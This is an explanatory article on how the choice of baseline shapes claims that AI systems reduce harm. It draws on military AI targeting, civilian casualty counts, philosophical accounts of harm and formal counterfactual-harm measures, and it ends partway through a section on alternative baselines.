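# Choosing the baseline for claims that an AI system reduces harm

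## What a claim of reduced harm compares

People who build or buy AI systems often defend them by saying they reduce harm. A car company might report that its driverless cars crash less often than human drivers do, or a developer might argue that its health chatbot gives fewer dangerous answers than a web search. Such claims compare the system with something else, called the baseline, and the same system can look safe against one baseline and dangerous against another.

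In military targeting, for example, analysts watch drone video, pick out people and vehicles, and check the surroundings for civilians before a commander approves a strike. A company might offer software that does part of this work and say that fewer civilians will die. Palantir, an American data company that supplies the Pentagon, makes such tools. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, Palantir engineers describe a check that searches a chosen radius around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing. The check always covers a worldwide list of protected sites, and the commander decides what other data to add. A second tool scans photographs, social media posts and similar material for signs of people nearby, and a targeting officer confirms or rejects what it finds. By November 2026 civilian protection had become the focus of the company's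 pitch, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

Even if the software does what its makers say, judging whether it reduces harm requires knowing what it is being compared with, whether the measure is deaths per strike or total deaths, and who counted the deaths.

### Compared with what

A baseline is the situation against which someone compares a system's results to say whether harm rose or fell. A hospital that compares a new diagnostic tool's rate of missed cancers with last year's rate is using a status quo baseline, which is the practice in place just before the system arrived, including its faults.

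The status quo for strike software is hard to define. David Deptula, a retired general who led the early air operations in Afghanistan, told the magazine that in 2015 the planners working against Islamic State in Syria could wait more than 45 days for approval of a target. The rules for some targets required complete certainty that no civilian would be harmed. Compared with that practice, faster software could do little to lower the deaths per strike but could greatly increase the number of strikes. Almost any modern strike looks far less harmful when the baseline is the city bombing of the Second World War. Improve the News Foundation (2026), a news-digest site, carried that comparison in its coverage of AI-assisted strikes on Iran. But nobody was proposing to flatten cities with unguided bombs in 2026, so the comparison reveals very little about what the software changed.

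The causal effect of a system depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the system. If a patient who consulted a symptom checker would otherwise have phoned a nurse, the phone call is the counterfactual. People can only estimate the counterfactual because they can't observe it.

One strike in Syria shows how much a claim of reduced harm can depend on the estimate of what would have happened without the AI system. In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the village of Barisha. Three farm labourers were driving home from an olive press about 300 metres away. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that human observers missed their vehicle but Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding targets in images and video with AI, detected it. The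 ground commander called in an attack, which killed two of the men and blew off the right arm of the third. If the software had not detected the vehicle, all three would probably have got home, though a helicopter crew might have spotted them a few minutes later.

Barisha therefore looks like an added use, one that would not have happened in any form without the new system. A replaced use takes the place of something that would have been done anyway by other means. *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a US working paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, describes the standard example, the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam. American aircraft attacked the bridge for seven years, with hundreds of sorties, before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. Those bombs replaced further raids of the old kind.

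The fair baseline for a strike that replaces a cruder one is the cruder strike. If the strike would not otherwise have happened, the baseline is no strike, and even a very precise weapon can only add to civilian deaths unless the attack prevents deaths elsewhere.

### Per strike or in total

Harm per use is the average harm from a single use, such as a strike, a mile or a consultation. If a hundred strikes kill ten civilians, the harm per use is a tenth of a death. Total harm is that average multiplied by the number of uses, so a thousand strikes at the same rate would kill a hundred civilians.

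Sales language tends to blur the difference between harm per strike and total harm. America can now "target more precisely, more accurately, more quickly", says Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir CEO* (2026). Precision and accuracy affect the harm each strike does, while speed affects the number of strikes. In the 2026 war on Iran, where US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, they struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or over 340 a day, according to figures in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. If one civilian had died for every hundred targets (an invented rate, for illustration), the total would have been 130. Halving that rate while tripling the number of targets would have raised the total to 195. In Somalia, the number of strikes more than doubled in the two years after Maven's arrival, according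 to Airwars figures cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

The number of strikes depends partly on restraint, meaning the rules, thresholds and habits that stop an actor from using a capability it has. For example, Obama-era rules required US forces in Somalia to have near certainty that a strike would not kill or injure civilians. The Intercept (2019) reported that President Trump lifted that requirement for parts of the country in March 2017. Restraint can also come from a pilot's judgement. In 2010, Houston Cantwell, now a retired brigadier general, was flying over an Afghan town when the convoy he was escorting came under fire. The rules allowed him to bomb the buildings the fire came from, but he held off because of the people who might be in and around them. A gunship with more suitable weapons dealt with the positions 15 minutes later.

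Restraint in using a weapon can increase or decrease while the weapon stays the same. If restraint changes in the same year that a new system is introduced, a simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects on harm.

### Counted by whom

Official and independent counts of civilian deaths caused by US forces in Somalia differ by more than an order of magnitude. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had officially acknowledged two deaths. Airwars, a non-profit group that records civilian harm from local reports and other open sources, put the number at between 71 and 139, counting cases that the command had confirmed or that at least two credible sources supported. A later Airwars tally, *US Forces in Somalia*, lists five deaths acknowledged by US forces and 91 to 167 that meet the group's standard, or 244 to 407 if every local allegation is included.

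Part of the gap comes from different definitions of a civilian. A military that presumes the people near a target to be fighters will record fewer civilian deaths from the same strike. Independent counts also have weaknesses. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several forces operate in Somalia, so broad criteria for inclusion may attribute other forces' attacks to the United States. Narrow criteria could lead counters to attribute covert American strikes to someone else.

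Recorded harm can still show a trend if the undercount is constant, but a change in how harm is counted can distort that trend. The Intercept (2026) reported, from an unreleased Pentagon document, that the department's centre for protecting civilians had cut most of its staff and scrapped a records database. After a change like that, a fall in recorded harm might only reflect less recording. The number of US strikes in Iraq and Syria that relied on Maven's algorithms also remains classified, as Shabibi notes in *Maven's dawn* (2026), the version of his investigation that Airwars published. Outside researchers therefore cannot compare strikes that used AI with those that did not.

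### Accuracy, blast and the choice of target

Before AI, the main technology that promised fewer civilian deaths was the guided weapon, a bomb or missile that steers itself to an aim point. An unguided bomb falls where its release, the wind and gravity take it, while a guided one can change its path in flight to correct for errors or weather (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Some guided weapons follow a laser beam that a crew holds on the target. Others use satellite positioning and gyroscopes to fly to a set of coordinates, and a tail kit can convert an unguided bomb into one of this type. The Pentagon defines a precision-guided munition as a guided weapon "intended to destroy a point target and minimize collateral damage", where collateral damage means unintended harm to civilians and their property.

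"Precise" can mean several things, and much of the argument about civilian harm depends on which meaning a speaker has in mind. One meaning is accuracy, or how close a weapon lands to its aim point. Militaries measure accuracy by circular error probable, the radius of the circle around the aim point in which half of the weapons land. The US Air Force Weapons School reserves the word "precision" for weapons with a radius of three metres or less, according to *Why the term 'precise' masks the real damage weapons cause*, an opinion article published by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. The radius doesn't show how far from the aim point the other half land, or anything about the explosion.

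A weapon's accuracy is separate from the size of its explosion. A scholar of drone crews, writing in The Conversation, uses "accuracy" for nearness to the aim point and "precision" for the size and predictability of the blast. By his figures, a 2,000-pound bomb with a guidance kit lands within 10 to 30 metres of its target and can be lethal up to several hundred metres away, so better guidance would do little to protect a family living across the street. The Hellfire, a much smaller laser-guided missile that drones carry, has a kill radius of 15 to 20 metres, according to RTÉ. One variant, the R9X, does not explode and strikes its target with six blades. The International Committee of the Red Cross makes the same distinction in legal terms. ICRC (2020) accepts that better accuracy would narrow the area a weapon affects, but warns that using a bomb whose destructive radius is large for its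 target risks breaking the law of war even when the bomb is guided.

Accuracy and a small blast don't help if the attacker has chosen the wrong target. A more accurate weapon is also more likely to hit that target, as the RTÉ article points out. On 29 August 2021, a Hellfire missile from a US drone hit the car its crew was aiming at, a Toyota Corolla in Kabul, and killed ten Afghan civilians. The Americans had mistaken the family's car for an Islamic State operative's. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) discusses this strike alongside the 2015 attack on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people, and the apparent US strike on an Iranian elementary school in March 2026, which killed at least 175.

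These distinctions show how far the history of guided weapons can serve as a test case for AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) recounts that the United States developed its Paveway series of laser-guided bombs during the Vietnam War. Governments have repeatedly promised that such weapons spare civilians, and for some campaigns outsiders have kept counts of civilian casualties against which to check those promises. Few other technologies promoted as reducing harm have such a long history, with both repeated promises and outside counts. The parallel is imperfect, though, because guidance improves accuracy, which permits smaller warheads, while targeting software such as Maven mostly affects the choice of target.

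### The dispute

Supporters of these systems argue that if a government refuses a better weapon, its forces go on using the worse one, and the civilians who die as a result belong in the calculation. The 2018 US working paper argues that more accurate weapons let commanders fire fewer of them and fit smaller warheads, and that AI could alert commanders to civilians they would otherwise have overlooked, so states should encourage the technology and not "stigmatize or ban" it. Two years earlier, a speaker from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, told the same UN forum that it makes little sense to ban weapons based on what technology can do today, since it may improve (CNAS, *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2016). Deptula applies the argument to restraint in using force. He recalls that strict rules once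 led the United States to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and asks how many people died because of it.

Critics reply that a comparison with a bad status quo can excuse almost anything. A worse practice can nearly always be found, and if the old one killed even more civilians, a system that kills a great many still counts as progress. The comparison also treats the old practice as fixed, although tighter rules or better intelligence might have improved it without new technology. The scholar in The Conversation writes that when circumstances are unclear, choosing not to shoot is the only sure way to protect civilians. On this view, the alternatives should include not striking at all, which vendors' comparisons usually leave out.

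Few of the people involved hold either position without qualification. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns for fewer civilian deaths, thinks AI could help militaries improve their record but worries that its speed will displace careful study of who is near a target. She cites Gaza, where Israel's military reportedly used AI to generate new targets after exhausting its pre-war list, while raising the number of civilian deaths it would accept for one senior Hamas operative from one to 15. The Israeli military has said that human analysts make the final decisions and that these comply with the law.

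The argument that refusal does harm works when an AI-assisted strike replaces a cruder one, but its defenders have to show that the cruder strike would have gone ahead. Critics have to show that the government might actually have adopted tighter rules or held fire, because a practice that no army was going to adopt is as poor a counterfactual as the bombing of Dresden.

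## Philosophical accounts of harm and the baseline each one uses

Arguments about refusing a weapon depend on what would have happened without it, and most philosophers who have tried to define harm rely on the same comparison. Their standard definition, the counterfactual comparative account, holds that an event harms someone overall if and only if that person would have been better off had the event not occurred (Hanna 2015, *Harm*). To find out what would have happened, philosophers imagine the "closest possible world", the situation most like the real one except that the event is missing. If a car breaks a cyclist's leg, the comparison is with the same cyclist riding home unhurt.

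The word "overall" matters because one event can do someone both harm and good. Life-saving surgery wounds the patient, which philosophers call a pro tanto harm (a harm in one respect), but it benefits him overall because he would have died without it.

### Two problem cases

In an influential 2012 critique of the counterfactual account, the philosopher Ben Bradley tested it on an omission, a case in which someone fails to help. Batman buys golf clubs to give to Robin, but the Joker persuades him to keep them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so on the counterfactual account Batman harmed him by keeping them. Bradley finds this implausible, since Batman merely failed to do Robin a favour. If he is right, a baseline in which someone provides a benefit can lead us to count an ordinary failure to provide it as harm.

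Bradley's other test involves preemption, in which one cause of harm acts before another can. Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. He would have died anyway, so on the counterfactual account the heart attack did not harm him. Bradley thinks it plainly did. He concluded from such cases that philosophers should "avoid appealing to the notion of harm at all in our moral theorizing". Immerman quotes this line in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, then tries to defend the notion.

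In *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, Klocksiem (2012) argues that judgements about what would have happened shift with context. In his version of the omission case, Archie buys a hat for Jughead and then keeps it. If Jughead was about to get the hat and something prevented it, people tend to see a harm. If Archie was never very likely to hand it over, they see only a failure to benefit Jughead. Archie's change of mind suggests that his intention to give the hat was weak, so even in the closest world where he doesn't change his mind, Jughead may still not get it.

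Hanna thinks this works only for some versions of the story. Suppose Archie firmly intends to give Jughead the hat, but a fashion critic mocks it and Archie keeps it because he now worries that Jughead will dislike it. In the closest world, he ignores the critic and gives the hat away. Hanna accepts that Archie harms Jughead slightly in this case. He reasons that the Joker harmed Robin by depriving him of the clubs, much as a thief harms a patient by stealing medicine on its way to her. The Joker could do this only through Batman's change of mind, and since that change had the same effect on Robin, Hanna concludes that it harmed him too. Whether Batman did anything wrong is a separate question. Hanna suspects that people resist his conclusion because they tend to call an act harmful only when they disapprove of it.

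Klocksiem and Hanna both argue that the heart attack harmed Batman in one respect but did not leave him worse off overall. They use this pro tanto harm to explain why the heart attack seems bad. Bradley grants that this has some force, because a man who knew he was about to die anyway would have little reason to care which cause killed him.

The philosopher Alastair Norcross imagines a case in which the basketball coach Bobby Knight loses his temper with a philosopher, Phil, and chokes him. Knight has been taking anger-management classes, and without them he would have torn Phil apart. On the counterfactual account, the choking therefore benefited Phil, because he would otherwise have suffered something worse. This implies that a man could make his assaults count as benefits just by becoming the sort of person who would otherwise do something much worse. Critics of military AI make a similar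 objection when a government compares its strikes with a more brutal practice of its own.

Hanna responds by changing the baseline for acts that people perform freely. He compares Phil's situation with the closest world in which Knight does not freely perform an act of the same type, and he sorts acts into types by the agent's most basic intentions. Knight meant to hurt Phil, so the baseline is a world in which Knight doesn't try to hurt him. If Knight could not control himself and choking Phil was his only way to avoid killing him, Hanna accepts that the choking benefited Phil.

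Immerman objects that the intention test can fail too. Suppose Knight also believes that hitting people with a baseball bat improves their character. If he hadn't set out to hurt Phil, he would have tried to improve Phil's character with the bat, which would have been worse than the choking. The choking would again not count as harm on Hanna's test. Jens Johansson and Olle Risberg reviewed several such repairs in 2019, found that the preemption problem recurred, and took this as a reason to abandon the counterfactual account.

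### Accounts with other baselines

One alternative is the historical account, which compares a person's condition with how it was before the event. Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, defends a version on which an event harms someone if it causes that person to be worse off than before. This account handles both of Bradley's cases. Batman was alive before the heart attack and dead after it, so it harmed him whatever the cannonball would have done. Robin had no clubs before Batman changed his mind and has none afterwards, so he was not harmed.

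Without the requirement that the event *cause* the decline, the account fails on a case that Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, calls Slow Decline. A patient with a worsening disease receives a treatment that slows the decline without stopping it. She is worse off after the treatment than before, but because of the disease. Before-and-after counts of civilian deaths have the same weakness. Medical researchers avoid this problem by comparing treated patients with similar untreated ones.

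Adding causation to an account of harm does not settle whether an act is harmful overall. Suppose a bystander pushes a pedestrian out of the path of a car, and the pedestrian falls and skins a knee. The push caused an injury the pedestrian did not have before, but it also saved the pedestrian's life. Immerman takes this to show that causes cannot replace counterfactuals when the question is overall harm. Zhou is defining harm in some respect, so the skinned knee may count as a harm even if the push was good on balance. Judging that balance still requires considering what the car would have done.

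Seana Shiffrin rejects comparative accounts of harm. She defines harm as a condition that clashes severely with a person's will, one that is "sufficiently antithetical or foreign" to that person (quoted in Rabenberg, *Harm*). Her account is attractive in cases like Jimmy's, described in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Seana Shiffrin, 'Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm'*. Jimmy has a painful, untreatable condition that he could not have been born without. Because no baseline includes a healthier Jimmy, it is hard to explain on a comparative account how anyone harmed him. On a non-comparative account, whether he was harmed depends only on the state he is in.

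Gardner (2014) agrees with Matthew Hanser, Judith Thomson, Bradley and other philosophers who find non-comparative accounts inadequate. One difficulty is that a person can suffer a loss without ending up in a bad condition. If someone steals half of a lottery winner's jackpot, the winner is still rich, but most people would say the thief harmed her. Such an account is also of limited use for a claim that a system *reduces* harm. It could settle which people a bombing campaign harmed, but saying that the campaign did less harm than another still requires comparing the two.

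Immerman keeps the comparison and argues that a good baseline should hold outside factors constant, as Slow Decline shows, and replace the event with something neutral. Knight's choking looks good only because the usual counterfactual account compares it with dismemberment. For the same reason, the account implies that a man who cheers up a sad friend with a few kind words harms her if he would otherwise have taken her out to dinner.

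Immerman's remaining requirement is that a baseline should keep harm separate from duty. He therefore rejects the moral minimum, in which the agent does only what morality requires, as a baseline. For example, a parent throws a rock at a dog that is about to attack a toddler, and injures the dog. Because the parent was obliged to act, there was no harm measured against the moral minimum, although the dog is clearly hurt. Legal standards raise the same difficulty. A strike can comply with the law of war and still kill civilians, so compliance cannot show that it did no harm.

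Immerman proposes the "worse than nothing" account, on which one person harms another by leaving them worse off than if the first person had done nothing to them. On this account, Knight harmed Phil, Batman did not harm Robin, and the kind words were a benefit. For a strike, the baseline is holding fire.

Immerman's account has drawbacks. If a man adopts a dog and then neglects it, he has arguably done nothing to the dog, so he has not harmed it. Immerman replies that neglect can be very wrong without being a harm, since owners take on obligations to their pets. The baseline also removes only the agent's own conduct and leaves everyone else's in place. Pulling a pedestrian away from a drunk driver is therefore not a harm, even if it dislocates her shoulder, but the account also leaves room for an agent to argue that a rival would have done the same thing anyway.

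### Formulas with a chosen default

Computer scientists have tried to make the counterfactual account precise enough for a machine to use. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) begins with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway, so 80 per cent survive. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. The survival rates are equal, but doctors prefer Treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived.

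To capture that difference, their formula compares what happened with what would have happened under a *default action*:

$$h(a,x,y)=\int_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}$$

Here *a* is the action taken, *x* the circumstances, *y* the outcome, *ā* the default action, and *y\** an outcome the default might have produced. *U* is utility, a number for how well off the person is. For each possible outcome of the default, the formula takes the amount by which the person would have been better off, counts it as zero if they would have been worse off, and weights it by its probability. The total is the expected loss compared with the default.

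If the default is no treatment, Treatment 1 causes no harm. Half the patients would have survived untreated, and Treatment 2 kills a fifth of that half, so its expected harm is 0.1 deaths per patient. It also saves 40 per cent of all patients from death, compared with 30 per cent for Treatment 1. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both treatments, which equals the rise in survival from 50 to 80 per cent.

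A user can make a decision rule avoid harm by subtracting a weighted measure of harm from the utility. Richens and colleagues tried this on a dose model for aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. The dose that reduced symptoms most on average was 19.3 milligrams a day. With a weight of 100 on harm, the best dose fell to 17.3 milligrams. Doses slightly below the most effective dose could cut expected harm by 90 per cent while reducing the treatment's effect by only 2 per cent.

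All of these results depend on the default. If Alice keeps her golf clubs and the default is that Bob gets none, she has done him no harm. If Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the natural default is that she hands them over, so keeping them harms him. If a doctor's guidelines call for Treatment 1, that treatment is the default, and doing nothing counts as harmful. For a passer-by with no duty to the patient, the default is no treatment, so doing nothing causes no harm. Richens and colleagues offer no general method for picking the default and leave the choice to whoever is asking whether harm occurred.

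In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern object that measuring harm against a default action can miss real injuries. Suppose a doctor prescribes the recommended drug and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the formula gives zero harm because the doctor followed them. Richens and colleagues avoid this problem in a very similar case by using no treatment as the default. They can do so because they have already judged that the patient was harmed, since the formula itself doesn't determine which default to use.

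Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being against which to judge the outcome. Roughly, an act harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level when a different act could have led to a better one. Their test for causation can hold some actual facts fixed, which solves the preemption problem. The cannonball did not kill Batman, and with that fact held fixed, he would have lived without the heart attack. In their military version, a drone misidentifies a refugee camp as a rebel camp and bombs it. The rebels were about to destroy the camp, so the refugees would have died anyway, but it still seems right that the drone harmed them.

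An evaluator must also choose the default utility. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, a customer who leaves nothing arguably harms the waiter, because the sensible default is an income that includes the tip. In much of Europe the default is no tip, so leaving nothing does not harm the waiter. Beckers and colleagues decline to give a general rule, because many factors can affect the choice and reasonable people disagree about it.

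In both approaches, the moral question therefore becomes which default to choose. Someone has to decide whether Bob was owed the clubs, or the waiter the tip, before anyone can do the calculation. Both teams count this as an advantage, and it is one when people state the default openly, because others can then dispute it. But a vendor may choose a default to suit the result, and the formula will still produce a respectable-looking number.

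People can also disagree about which alternatives were available. In another of Beckers and colleagues' examples, an autonomous car will hit a stationary vehicle in eight seconds. The manufacturer assumes that a driver needs ten seconds to take control, so the car steers into the safety fence and slightly injures its passenger, Bob. If the only alternative was the crash, the manufacturer can say that hitting the fence was justified because the crash would have been worse. Bob says the car should have alerted him because he could have swerved around the obstacle. If he is right, and alerting him counts as an alternative, the car made him worse off than it needed to.

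### When each step looks acceptable and the last is worse

Default actions usually come from current practice, and current practice changes. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show what can go wrong when each new treatment becomes the baseline for the next. Their example is hypothetical. It concerns patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made them ill, and it ranks six outcomes from worst to best:

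1. death within a year
2. extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, which resists strong antibiotics
3. multiple drug-resistant tuberculosis, which resists weak antibiotics
4. latent tuberculosis
5. a full cure with side effects
6. a full cure without side effects

Each outcome's utility is its position in the list. The expected utility of a treatment is the average of these scores, weighted by how often each outcome occurs.

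| Option | Outcomes | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 keep latent infection | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 extensively resistant, 1/2 cured with side effects | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 multiple drug-resistant, 1/6 cured without side effects | 3.5 |

Suppose doctors switch to a new treatment if at least as many patients would do better on it as would do worse. Nobody can see how the same patient would have fared on both treatments, so a trial gives only a range for each of these numbers.

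The doctors first compare strong antibiotics with no treatment. Every patient who would have died without treatment does better with the antibiotics. Those who would have kept a latent infection do better if the drug cures them and worse if they develop resistance. If all the patients who would have died are among the cured, then the half who develop resistance would have been better off untreated. If they are all among the resistant instead, a third of patients do worse. Between a third and a half of patients therefore do worse and between a half and two-thirds do better, so the doctors switch to strong antibiotics.

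Next, the doctors compare weak antibiotics with strong ones, and the ranges are identical. Patients who would have had the extensively resistant form now have the less resistant one, some who would have had side effects now have none, and the doctors switch again.

But between two-thirds and five-sixths of patients do worse on weak antibiotics than with no treatment. The one-sixth who would have died untreated are better off, while most of those who would have kept a latent infection now have a drug-resistant one. Each of the two switches passed the test, but the doctors now use a treatment that would have failed it at the start.

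The rule leads them there because it counts how many patients gain or lose, not by how much. Saving one patient's life counts the same as sparing another nausea. Sawant and Stensrud chose the numbers to show the effect as clearly as possible, so the example doesn't show how often it occurs in practice. The effect cannot occur with only two outcomes, such as death and survival. But many evaluations of AI systems distinguish several grades of harm, and a developer who tests each version only against the previous one could make the same mistake.

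They propose comparing expected utilities instead. Each treatment then has a single score, so the comparisons cannot form a cycle. In the tuberculosis example, all three treatments score 3.5, so there is no evidence that any of them is harmful compared with the others.

That tie depends on the scale. If the outcomes score 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics rank first with 6, then weak antibiotics with 5 and no treatment with about 4.2. If they score 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order reverses, with no treatment at about 6.7, weak antibiotics at 5.8 and strong antibiotics at 5. Both scales rank the outcomes in the same order, and Sawant and Stensrud say that a suitable scale can produce any ranking of the three treatments. Expected utility guarantees a consistent answer, but someone still has to decide how much worse one outcome is than another.

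The remedy also discards what Richens and colleagues wanted to measure. Their two treatments have the same expected utility, but one kills patients who would have lived. Anyone who thinks that difference matters can instead get consistency by keeping the baseline fixed. If the doctors had compared every treatment with no treatment, they would have adopted the strong antibiotics and rejected the weak ones. For a series of AI systems, that means comparing each new version with the practice before the first one, as well as with its predecessor.

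### Better on average, worse for some

The same tension between averages and individuals arises when software helps people make decisions. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, studied aids that give a person a shortlist of possible answers and require them to choose from it. A shortlist helps by removing wrong answers, but it does harm when it leaves out a right answer that the person would have found alone.

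They tested the idea on blurred photographs that people had to sort into 16 categories. One data set held 32,431 answers from 145 people working without help, and the researchers used a statistical model to predict how people would do with shortlists. On the hardest images they used, simulated experts working alone were right 77 per cent of the time. Another data set held 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who had used shortlists drawn up by one of the image classifiers.

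In both data sets, shortlists could raise average accuracy, but every setting that shortened the list also turned some correct answers into wrong ones. In the first data set, the most accurate settings exceeded a limit of one such error per hundred cases. These estimates assume that a person who picks the right answer from a long list would also pick it from a shorter list that still contains it. That is plausible, but no experiment can check it directly, because nobody can see the same image for the first time twice. Experiments can check a weaker assumption, but it often gives only a wide range for the harm.

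Beckers and colleagues describe how such a trade-off could end in a dispute. A hospital uses software that reads brain scans more accurately overall than its doctors do. The software misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family says a human would probably have caught it, so the right baseline is a doctor reading that scan. The hospital answers that the software was the best policy available, and that the fair comparison is with the results such a policy could have produced. Both could be right about the facts, because the software may have saved more patients than the doctors would have, and this patient may still have died because the hospital used it.

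## Five baselines for one system, and why they disagree

The family and the hospital in the brain-scan dispute compared the same software with different baselines. An invented example shows how much a verdict can change when only the baseline changes.

In a fictional health region, 1,000 patients a month develop early signs of an emergency such as a stroke. Of these, 600 speak to a nurse, and the nurses miss 2 per cent of these emergencies. The other 400 get no advice, and 6 per cent of them don't recognise their emergency in time. The region is considering an AI adviser that would serve all 1,000 patients and miss 3 per cent of emergencies, or 30 a month.

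| Baseline | In the invented region | Missed emergencies a month | The AI's 30, by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | Nurses see 600 patients, 400 get no advice | 12 + 24 = 36 | 6 fewer |
| Status quo projected forward | Planned hiring lets nurses see 800 | 16 + 12 = 28 | 2 more |
| No service | Nobody gets advice | 60 | 30 fewer |
| Best available alternative | Nurses see everyone | 20 | 10 more |
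| Required standard | Regulators allow a miss rate of 1.5 per cent | 15 | 15 more |

The AI beats two of the baselines but not the other three. A salesman and a nurses' union could therefore truthfully tell the region opposite things: he could say that the AI would halve the number of missed emergencies compared with no service, and the union could reply that it would raise the number by half compared with nurses for everyone.

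### Today's practice and its likely future

The status quo is the easiest baseline to check. The region's records would show the 36 missed emergencies, while most of the other figures depend on a forecast or an assumption.

But existing practice may be unjust or negligent. If the 400 patients without advice live in poor districts where the region has never paid for enough nurses, even slightly less neglect counts as progress against this baseline. The total also doesn't show who gains and who loses. With the AI, missed emergencies would fall from 24 to 12 among those 400 patients but rise from 12 to 18 among the 600 who now see a nurse.

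The status quo projected forward is what would happen without the new system, allowing for changes already under way. The region already plans to hire nurses, so buying the AI instead would mean two more missed emergencies a month than if it kept to that plan. Government analysts usually prefer this baseline. Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC) checks the government's estimates of what regulations will cost. Its guide *Counterfactuals* (2020) warns that "do nothing" is not the same as the status quo. If a rule affects a shrinking industry such as shipbuilding, the baseline should include the shrinkage. For a proposed ban on selling energy drinks to children, officials assumed that the market would otherwise grow by 2 per cent and then tested other rates.

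American practice is similar. GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023), a group at George Washington University, compared the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the US government's manual for analysing regulations, with a 2023 draft. Both encourage agencies to consider changes in markets and other outside factors. This advice still applies, because the government withdrew the final 2023 version in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*).

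The size of the adjustment can matter a lot. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, define the baseline for an AI agent as the value people would get if nobody deployed it, including any progress they would make on their own. In their toy example, the state of the world is a square on a 48-by-48 grid, and people prefer squares near a particular point. People have already brought the world close to that point and will probably bring it closer. Staying put would be worth about 4.1, and the expected progress adds 3.7, so the baseline is about 7.8. An agent that froze the world would fall far below the baseline without making anything worse than today.

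Projections are guesses, and people with a stake in the result can choose a convenient one. A paper from the International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA) describes a land-use plan for 200,000 acres of rural San Diego County. The analysts compared it with all the development that the old plan allowed, although 90 per cent of it had never happened. The new plan allowed less, so they judged its environmental effects to be positive, even though actual development would rise by 500 per cent. If the old plan had allowed 100 houses and people had built 10, the new plan would have led to 60.

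In the invented region, the verdict depends on how much hiring actually happens. If nurses see *n* patients a month, the number of missed emergencies is

$$0.02n + 0.06(1000-n) = 60 - 0.04n$$

which equals the AI's 30 when *n* is 750. If the region reaches its target of 800, the nurses do better than the AI. If it reaches only 700, they miss 32 emergencies and the AI does better.

The result also depends on the period measured. If hiring proceeded evenly over a year, the region's monthly misses would fall to the AI's level in the ninth month. Over the whole year, though, the region would still miss 380 emergencies and the AI 360, and the region would need another ten months to make up the difference. A vendor reporting the first year and a critic reporting the third could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same forecast.

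One safeguard is to fix the baseline before anyone sees the results. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes this for pricing the side effects of AI agents. A contract specifies which "do nothing" action to compare with, so the agent's operator can't pick a flattering one later.

An accurate forecast can still make a poor baseline. When Britain changed its aviation rules to match a new European Union regulation, officials first estimated a benefit of £9 billion. Their baseline assumed that every other EU country would adopt the regulation and Britain would not, which would in effect have grounded British aircraft. That might have been a fair prediction, but comparing against it could not show whether the regulation itself was any good. The RPC recounts that officials then revised the estimate using a baseline in which the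 regulation did not exist. In the invented region, a vendor could similarly make the AI look much better by predicting that the nurses' phone line was about to close.

### No service at all

The no-service baseline shows how people would manage with no help at all. It is the right comparison for a place that has no nurses and no prospect of getting any. It also shows whether a service does any good, which a comparison between two services can't show, since both might be useless.

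The no-service baseline misleads when some people already have help. Compared with no service, the AI prevents 30 missed emergencies a month, but the existing nurses already prevent 24 of those, so the region would gain only six. Vendors can inadvertently use this baseline when they test their product on patients who have no other source of advice and then sell it to clinics whose patients do.

Removing the AI also differs from removing all help. In Marklund and colleagues' baseline, nobody deploys the agent, but people carry on with their other activities. In the invented region, that would mean 36 missed emergencies a month now and perhaps 28 later.

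### The best alternative and the required standard

The best available alternative is the least harmful option the region could choose instead of the AI. Supporters of this baseline argue that buying the AI leaves less money for nurses, so a system that improves on a poor service may still be a bad purchase. Comparing the AI only with the status quo leaves out what else the money could have bought.

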